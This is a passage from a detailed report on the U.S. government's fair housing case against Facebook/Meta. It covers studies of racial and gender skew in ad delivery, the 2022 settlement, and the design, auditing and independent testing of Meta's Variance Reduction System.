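Facebook told ProPublica that "HUD had no evidence and finding that our AI systems discriminate against people." HUD had issued a finding of reasonable cause, though no judge had ruled on the charge. Facebook's objection about evidence was stronger. HUD explained how an algorithm could discriminate, but its known tests covered the targeting menus rather than ad delivery, and it gave no source for its only figure on the audiences that ads actually reached.

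Ali and colleagues, from Northeastern University, the University of Southern California and the nonprofit Upturn, published a study of Facebook's ad delivery on April 3, 2019, six days after the charge. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, which users saw millions of times. They gave competing ads the same audience, budget and running time, so differences in who saw the ads had to come from the ads themselves and how Facebook handled them.

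Facebook tells advertisers the sex, age and location of an ad's viewers but not their race, so the researchers used location as a substitute. They took North Carolina voter records, which list race, and uploaded those of white voters from one group of media markets and Black voters from another. If the Raleigh voters they uploaded were white, they could infer that a viewer Facebook reported in Raleigh was white. They ran each housing ad a second time with the races swapped, in case people in Raleigh and Charlotte liked different homes.

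| Media markets | Audience A | Audience B |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Raleigh–Durham | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| Charlotte, Greensboro, Greenville–New Bern, Greenville–Spartanburg | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |

About 10 percent of deliveries fell outside these markets, so the race of those viewers is unknown.

The housing ads offered homes to rent or buy, from fixer-uppers to luxury properties. Their audiences ranged from about 51 percent Black, for cheap houses to buy, to over 72 percent Black, for luxury rentals. This gap of about 20 percentage points between ads with identical targeting is the evidence of skew. The higher figure is weak evidence of skew on its own, because a generic ad linking to Google reached a similar audience. Black voters on the list may have been easier to match to Facebook accounts, or more active.

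The same housing ads showed little skew by sex. This fits poorly with HUD's most specific allegation, which was about sex, though a small set of ads in one state can't rule out such a skew elsewhere.

The researchers also tested whether budget contributes to skew. When they ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the audience went from over 55 percent men at the lowest budgets to under 45 percent at the highest, as one would expect if advertisers compete harder for women. Budget could not explain the differences among the housing ads, which all had the same budget and faced the same competition.

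The image mattered much more than the text. The audience for a bodybuilding site's ad was over 75 percent men, and the audience for a cosmetics site's ad was over 90 percent women. With blank images and no text, the audiences were 48 and 40 percent men, respectively. When the researchers swapped the two images while the ads were running, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

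That speed suggested that Facebook's software was analyzing the images rather than learning from users' reactions. To check, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98 percent transparent, so that people saw a white square but the image data remained in the file. Among all US users, the audience was about 58 percent men for the invisible masculine images and about 44 percent men for the invisible feminine ones. These audiences were statistically indistinguishable from those for the visible versions. Since viewers couldn't tell the ads apart, Facebook must have been classifying the images automatically and using the classifications to decide who saw them. The test measured differences by sex, and the ads were not for housing.

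Ali and colleagues could not say which features of their housing ads caused the skew or how Facebook delivered housing ads in general. They wrote that skew was not necessarily wrong, but called it "potentially discriminatory in a legal sense" for housing and jobs. The paper is good evidence that delivery could skew a housing ad's audience by race without the advertiser's help.

#### Removing the sensitive inputs

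An obvious fix would be to stop the algorithms from using protected characteristics. Facebook had agreed to do this for Lookalike Audiences in the NFHA settlement, and it called the new version Special Ad Audiences.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested the new tool that December. They uploaded a list of 10,000 men from New York voter records and asked each version of the tool to find similar users. The people who saw their ad were over 99 percent men when it targeted the old tool's audience and over 95 percent men when it targeted the new tool's audience. The new tool's algorithm no longer had the gender field, but it had plenty of other data that differed between men and women.

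The test used an all-male list, which few landlords would have, and a generic ad for Google's search engine. The results on race were only suggestive. An audience built from Black voters in North Carolina included 62 percent of a large sample of the state's Black voters and 12 percent of a similar white sample, but the researchers did not know the race of most people in the audience. They thought the tool was working as designed but that the design was inadequate, and they did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement.

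#### The government's own tests

The U.S. Department of Justice cited the 95 percent result in its 2022 complaint and added tests of ad delivery. It placed over 150 real ads for single-family homes in two adjacent towns in the New York area, one more than 60 percent African American and the other more than 90 percent white. The eligible audience lived nearby and contained equal numbers of Black and white users, matched on income, sex and age. Facebook delivered the ads more than 80,000 times.

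The department alleged that Facebook steered ads for the mostly white town toward white users and ads for the mostly Black town toward Black users. It said further tests showed that users' expressed interest in living in one of the towns did not explain the difference. It also reported racial disparities in tests outside the New York area.

This design is closer to HUD's theory than the North Carolina experiment was, because it used real listings and ruled out income as an explanation. The department called the steering "substantial and highly statistically significant" but did not publish the size of the difference, so readers cannot check whether it was substantial. With so many deliveries, even a small difference could be highly significant. If each town's ads had 40,000 deliveries and we treat every delivery as independent, a gap of one percentage point in the share of Black viewers would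 be significant at the 99 percent level.

#### What Facebook allegedly knew

The most damaging allegations in the complaint concern Facebook's own knowledge. The department alleged that in 2018 Facebook:

- acknowledged that race and sex were among the variables in its delivery algorithms;
- recognized that using these algorithms "involved disparate treatment" and that they also raised disparate impact concerns;
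- knew that delivery would reintroduce bias even if it removed protected characteristics from the targeting options and the Lookalike tool.

Employees also allegedly acknowledged that year that removing protected characteristics as inputs was not enough, which Sapiezynski and colleagues found in 2019. If all this is accurate, the claim of "no evidence" was at best true only of the evidence HUD had. However, the complaint does not quote any documents or name the employees, and no court tested the allegations.

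#### From skew to unlawful discrimination

A skewed audience does not by itself prove a violation. A disparate treatment claim depends on which data the algorithm used to choose people, and outside tests can't show this directly because they reveal only who saw an ad. The alleged 2018 acknowledgements therefore matter more to such a claim than another experiment would.

Facebook's defence against a disparate impact claim is that it shows people the ads they are most likely to want. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, reports that Meta also claims any discrepancies will even out at scale. Brody, who led the legal team that developed that case, responds by citing a 1950 Supreme Court decision on segregated railroad dining, which held that low average demand among Black passengers did not justify refusing an individual passenger a seat. The decision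 rested on a transport statute, so it is an analogy rather than a precedent for housing ads.

The two-town test is a better answer to the claim about scale, because Black and white users could see the same number of housing ads overall and still be shown homes in different towns. Such steering would reinforce segregation.

Past exclusion may also distort the measure of relevance. The Justice Department argued that people whom landlords had excluded from housing ads before 2019 never had the chance to click on them, so an algorithm trained on clicks would probably underestimate their interest in housing. This is plausible, but the department gave no estimate of the effect.

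Even a legitimate aim would not protect Facebook if it could achieve that aim in a less discriminatory way. Ali and colleagues suggested showing some ads to a random sample of the eligible audience, or moving housing ads to a separate section that users could search. Random selection would remove the effect of predicted interest, but the price differences would continue to skew audiences if advertisers still had to outbid each other.

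### The dispute over user data

Facebook told Axios that the talks had broken down because HUD "insisted on access to sensitive information — like user data — without adequate safeguards." It told ProPublica that it had declined, for privacy reasons, to give HUD data about who was seeing ads.

There is a serious case for refusing to hand over this data. Records of which ads people saw, combined with the data used to select them, could reveal the religion, disabilities or family circumstances of millions of users who had no part in the dispute. Copying this information into government files to investigate its misuse could create a new risk.

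But it is hard to judge whether HUD's request was unreasonable, because neither side said what HUD had asked for or what safeguards they had discussed. HUD's spokesman said only that both sides were bound not to disclose sensitive negotiations. A table showing how many men and women saw each housing ad would raise far fewer privacy problems than a file of named users. Facebook already gave advertisers that breakdown for their own ads.

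Facebook's refusal to share its evidence about ad delivery also weakens its "no evidence" defence. That evidence was the best available, so Facebook was partly responsible for the gaps in HUD's case.

HUD could still have measured much of this by itself. It could have bought housing ads, targeted them at everyone and checked the viewers' sex in Facebook's standard reports. It could also have used voter records to estimate their race, as Ali and colleagues did for a few thousand dollars. Religion, disability and familial status would have been much harder to measure, since Facebook's reports did not cover them and voter records would not have helped. Test ads could not have shown which inputs the algorithms used, or how Facebook had delivered real landlords' ads across the country. HUD needed Facebook's cooperation or a court order to find that out.

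## From HUD to the Justice Department, and what followed, 2019 to 2026

On April 16, 2019, 19 days after the charge, Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the case, so HUD never asked its own judges for such an order. The Fair Housing Act gives either side 20 days to make this choice, and the other side cannot veto it. Facebook got a judge from outside HUD but took on the risk of punitive damages.

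When a party elects to have a HUD charge decided in federal court, the Justice Department takes over the case. The Act requires the Attorney General to sue within 30 days, which here meant by mid-May 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the two sides agreed to suspend the deadline while they tried to settle, and they eventually moved it to June 21, 2022. They told the court in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022) that they had spent "over three years negotiating". The talks began under President Trump and ended under President Biden. The department filed its complaint and the settlement together on the day of the deadline, so it never had to prove its allegations.

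### The complaint of June 2022

The complaint shows how government lawyers reworked HUD's accusation once they had three more years and their own test results.

| | HUD's charge, 2019 | Justice Department's complaint, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting menus, Lookalike Audiences and delivery | Yes | Yes |
| Different prices for different users | Yes | No |
| Making homes unavailable, 804(a) | Yes | Yes |
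| Discriminatory terms or services, 804(b) | Yes | No |
| Discriminatory advertising, 804(c) | Yes | Yes |
| Telling people a home is unavailable when it is not, 804(d) | No | Yes |
| Pattern or practice of discrimination | No | Yes |
| Theory of discrimination | Not specified | Disparate treatment and disparate impact |

Facebook never told anyone that an apartment was taken, so the department's Section 804(d) claim relied on a HUD regulation under which "limiting information" about suitably priced homes can violate the provision. That description fits the department's two-town test fairly well, since Facebook allegedly showed Black and white users with similar incomes homes in different places.

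The Attorney General can bring a pattern-or-practice claim without a referral from HUD, and the Justice Department sought damages and a civil penalty under this part of the Act.

In its disparate treatment claim, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that Facebook knew its data contained or encoded protected characteristics, gave that data to algorithms built to use anything that predicted clicks, and failed to block or correct the results. The department did not accuse anyone at Facebook of wanting to keep a group out of a neighborhood. A court might have resisted the argument, because foreseeing an unequal result is not normally enough to prove disparate treatment. The argument looks strongest for sex, which Facebook required users to disclose, or indicate through their pronouns, when they signed up.

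The Justice Department was more cautious in its disparate impact claims about algorithms than HUD had been in its charge. It alleged an unlawful effect "at least based on race" for delivery and "at least based on sex" for Lookalike Audiences, which is roughly what the tests had measured. But it named all seven protected characteristics in its intent claims.

The complaint also contained new evidence about targeting. Facebook had long maintained that "multicultural affinity" was not race, but at a panel in March 2016 one of its executives said the company had a "multicultural cluster" that identified who was "in the African American demographic". The department added that in April 2021, two years after the NFHA settlement, advertisers could still target credit ads with options Facebook had said it prohibited.

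The U.S. Department of Justice called the suit its first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

### What Meta agreed to

Meta denied wrongdoing and disputed that the Act applied to its conduct. The settlement contains no admission or finding of liability. Judge John Koeltl approved it on June 27, 2022. Under the deferential standard for reviewing settlements, he had to decide only whether it was fair, reasonable and consistent with the public interest, not which side was right.

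Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time. It took in about that much every 32 seconds in 2021, when its advertising revenue was about $114.9 billion. The settlement included no compensation for users who had missed housing ads, although the complaint had asked for damages.

The required changes to Meta's ad system mattered far more than the money. Meta had to keep the targeting limits from the NFHA settlement, and the government got 30 days to review any new targeting option for housing ads. If the government objected and the two sides could not agree, Meta needed the court's permission to add the option. The government's settlement covered ads for mortgages, homeowner's insurance and appraisals as well as homes, so there was no need to decide whether a lender's ad falls under section 804(c).

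The settlement also required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of 2022. Meta had introduced the tool in 2019 as a fix for Lookalike Audiences. Cormican (2022), in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*, announced that Meta would also retire it for job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require.

For delivery, Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the audience that saw a housing ad more closely match the eligible audience by sex and estimated race or ethnicity. If Meta and the government could not agree by December 2022 on how well the VRS had to perform, the settlement would lapse and the government could resume litigation. They reached a final agreement in January 2023, after a short extension.

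The VRS left out religion, disability and familial status, and covered national origin only to the extent that it overlaps with Hispanic ethnicity. The department had alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms used data about all four characteristics. Meta would have had to infer many users' religion or disabilities to measure skews in ad delivery along those lines, which would have raised privacy problems.

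### How the VRS works

The system first builds a baseline from the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It weights each user by how many ads they saw, so someone who saw 200 ads counts twice as much as someone who saw 100. If women in the eligible audience use Facebook more than men do, they will make up a larger share of the baseline than they would in a simple headcount.

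Once a housing ad is running, the VRS compares the baseline with the ad's impressions, meaning the times Meta has displayed it. The "variance" is the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two to match. If the baseline is 50 percent men and 50 percent women, but 40 percent of an ad's impressions go to men and 60 percent to women, the variance is:

½ × (|50% − 40%| + |50% − 60%|) = 10%

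Meta takes people's sex from what they put in their profiles. It estimates probabilities for their race from surnames and ZIP codes, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, and sorts people into four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. It adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.

The VRS then corrects the ad's delivery by changing its bids. In the invented auction described earlier, the landlord's $10 bid gave the apartment ad a score of $0.10 for women, and it lost to a rival ad at $0.15. If the VRS multiplied the bid for women by 1.6, the ad would score $0.16 and win. If it also multiplied the bid for men by 0.7, the ad's score for men would fall from $0.20 to $0.14 and it would stop winning.

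The real system is less direct because it does not receive any individual's sex or race. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that a machine-learning model receives a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad and the latest variance figures for the ad as a whole. It predicts whether raising or lowering the bid for that person is more likely to reduce the variance. The summary can still reflect sex or race indirectly, and the method could hardly work if it didn't.

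Meta's engineers reported in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the system had achieved "significant improvements" in simulations and live comparisons.

### Targets and the outside reviewer

The agreed targets set the shares of housing ads that had to stay within a variance of 10 percent and within 5 percent. They rose in three steps during 2023, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court. Ads with more than 1,000 impressions made up the vast majority of housing ads on Meta's platforms. The table gives the first and last targets for these ads, and the results for May to August 2024.

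| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% of ads | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, but about one in seven of these ads still had a racial variance above 10 percent. The targets for ads with at least 300 impressions were slightly lower, and Meta met those too. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions had no targets.

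The results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent, to check its compliance every four months. The firm had also verified Meta's compliance for May to August 2023 and January to April 2024.

Guidehouse recalculated the variances from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its results matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point. The match shows that Meta did its arithmetic correctly, but it is much weaker evidence that the totals were right. Guidehouse did not buy test ads of its own to check them.

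Guidehouse tested Meta's method on artificial data. It found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group (the threshold was 50 percent), and that the privacy noise could make some small ads look more balanced than they were. In the real data, some audience samples were smaller than Meta had requested, and Meta's calculations left out some impressions. Guidehouse concluded that none of these issues changed the outcome, because Meta had exceeded its targets by more than the largest error the problems in the real data could have caused.

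### An independent test

Imana and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Southern California, ran the first independent experiments on the VRS. They took ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and ran each one twice. They labeled one copy as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on, and left the other unlabeled. They avoided real housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to label those. Each copy had a $20 budget and ran for 24 hours, with an audience drawn from North Carolina voter records and balanced by race and sex.

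In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 percent without the VRS and below 10 percent with it. In 15 of those pairs, the variance with the VRS was below 5 percent. There was less variance to reduce for sex, since 15 of 18 ads were already below 5 percent without the system.

The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that had used the VRS. This weakens the result, because those ads' audiences were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But ads for golf and for Black women's hair products would not normally reach similar audiences, so the VRS was probably working as Meta intended.

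Turning on the VRS also reduced the number of people an ad reached by an average of 9.82 percent and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02 percent. In the invented auction, the landlord now bids $16 a click for women and loses the men who were cheaper to reach, which shows why this can happen. A balanced audience does little for apartment hunters if fewer people from every group see the ad, and in four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups being compared.

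The settlement allowed this because it counted impressions rather than people. In an extreme example from Imana and colleagues, Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex receives half the impressions, so the variance is zero against an even baseline.

The targets also gave a small ad the same weight as a huge one. Using data on political ads, the researchers calculated that if Meta let the largest 19 percent of ads miss the 10 percent racial target, nearly 79 percent of all impressions would go uncorrected. They had no evidence that Meta had done this, and housing ads may be distributed differently. But Guidehouse received impression counts for each ad, so it could have checked.

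Meta had extended the VRS to job and credit ads voluntarily, without agreeing to any targets for them. When the researchers labeled the hair product ad as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its impressions went to Black users. The figure was 55 to 60 percent when they labeled it as a job or credit ad, and 60 to 65 percent with no label. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests the voluntary version was much weaker than the one for housing ads.

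As an alternative, Imana and colleagues split the budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and ran a separate campaign for each group. This reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. A landlord could not easily copy this, since Meta does not let housing advertisers select people by sex or race. Meta would have to split the budget for advertisers, and openly running separate campaigns by race might invite a legal challenge.

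*Into the Unknown* (2026) also proposes splitting budgets to reduce skew, including on platforms with no equivalent of the VRS. The paper describes the VRS but does not test it, so the 2025 experiments remain the main independent evidence on how well it works.

### The end of court oversight

The settlement was due to expire on June 27, 2026. No public source shows whether court oversight ended that day or whether Meta has kept the VRS running since.

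The settlement did not require a further ruling to end. The court's orders to Meta and its power to enforce them lasted only for the agreed term, as did the government's promise not to sue Meta over related conduct. The government permanently gave up only the claims it already had in June 2022. Unless the two sides agreed to an extension, Meta can now switch off the VRS, and the government can sue over anything Meta has done since the settlement took effect.

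The latest evidence from before the deadline suggests that Meta had kept both the VRS and its limits on ad targeting. *Into the Unknown*, from May 2026, describes the VRS as operating. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers updated that month, still barred housing advertisers from using lookalike audiences or targeting by age, gender or ZIP code. But the guide does not mention the VRS, and Meta could drop the system without changing anything advertisers see.

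Public reporting had become sparse well before then. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated on January 21, 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from October 2024 with an update that December. Guidehouse may have kept reporting privately, since the settlement required it to report to the government and Meta but not to the public.

### Other platforms and the retreat from disparate impact

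On the day of the charge, The Washington Post reported that HUD had told Google and Twitter in 2018 that it was also examining their ad practices. HUD has not announced a charge against either company. In June 2020, Google said it had been working with HUD and would restrict targeting for housing, job and credit ads. Google's *Housing in personalized advertising* now prohibits housing advertisers in the United States and Canada from targeting by gender, age, parental status, marital status or ZIP code. These rules limit advertisers' choices, like those Facebook accepted in 2019, but do not correct any skew that Google's own algorithms introduce.

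In spring 2024, HUD issued guidance applying the lessons of the Facebook case to the whole industry. HUD warned that both advertisers and platforms could violate the Act through targeting or delivery, and urged platforms to test their systems for discriminatory results. It withdrew the guidance in September 2025, along with other fair housing guidance. The Act and HUD's advertising rule still applied, but platforms no longer had a federal document explaining how HUD interpreted the Act and the rule.

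By then the second Trump administration had turned against disparate impact altogether. In April 2025 the president issued an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to review existing court settlements that relied on the theory. He argued in the order that disparate impact pushes businesses into "racial balancing" to avoid lawsuits, and that this conflicts with the principle of treating people as individuals. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations and leaving the question to the courts.

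Fair housing groups, including the NFHA, object that the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims under the Act in 2015, and that a president cannot repeal a statute by order. They also argue that intent is very hard to prove, especially when an algorithm makes the decision. The Court valued disparate impact as a way to uncover hidden prejudice, but warned that careless use of it could lead to racial quotas.

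The VRS is a good test of this disagreement. It adjusts bids until an ad's audience has roughly the right racial mix. A critic could fairly call this racial balancing. A defender would answer that the right mix is that of the advertiser's own eligible audience, and that the system only undoes a skew Meta's algorithms created. The critic's point is stronger when the skew reflects real differences in what people want to see. The government alleged that the skew in its two-town test did not reflect such differences, which would favor the defender.

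The executive order left disparate treatment claims alone, and private plaintiffs can still sue under either theory.
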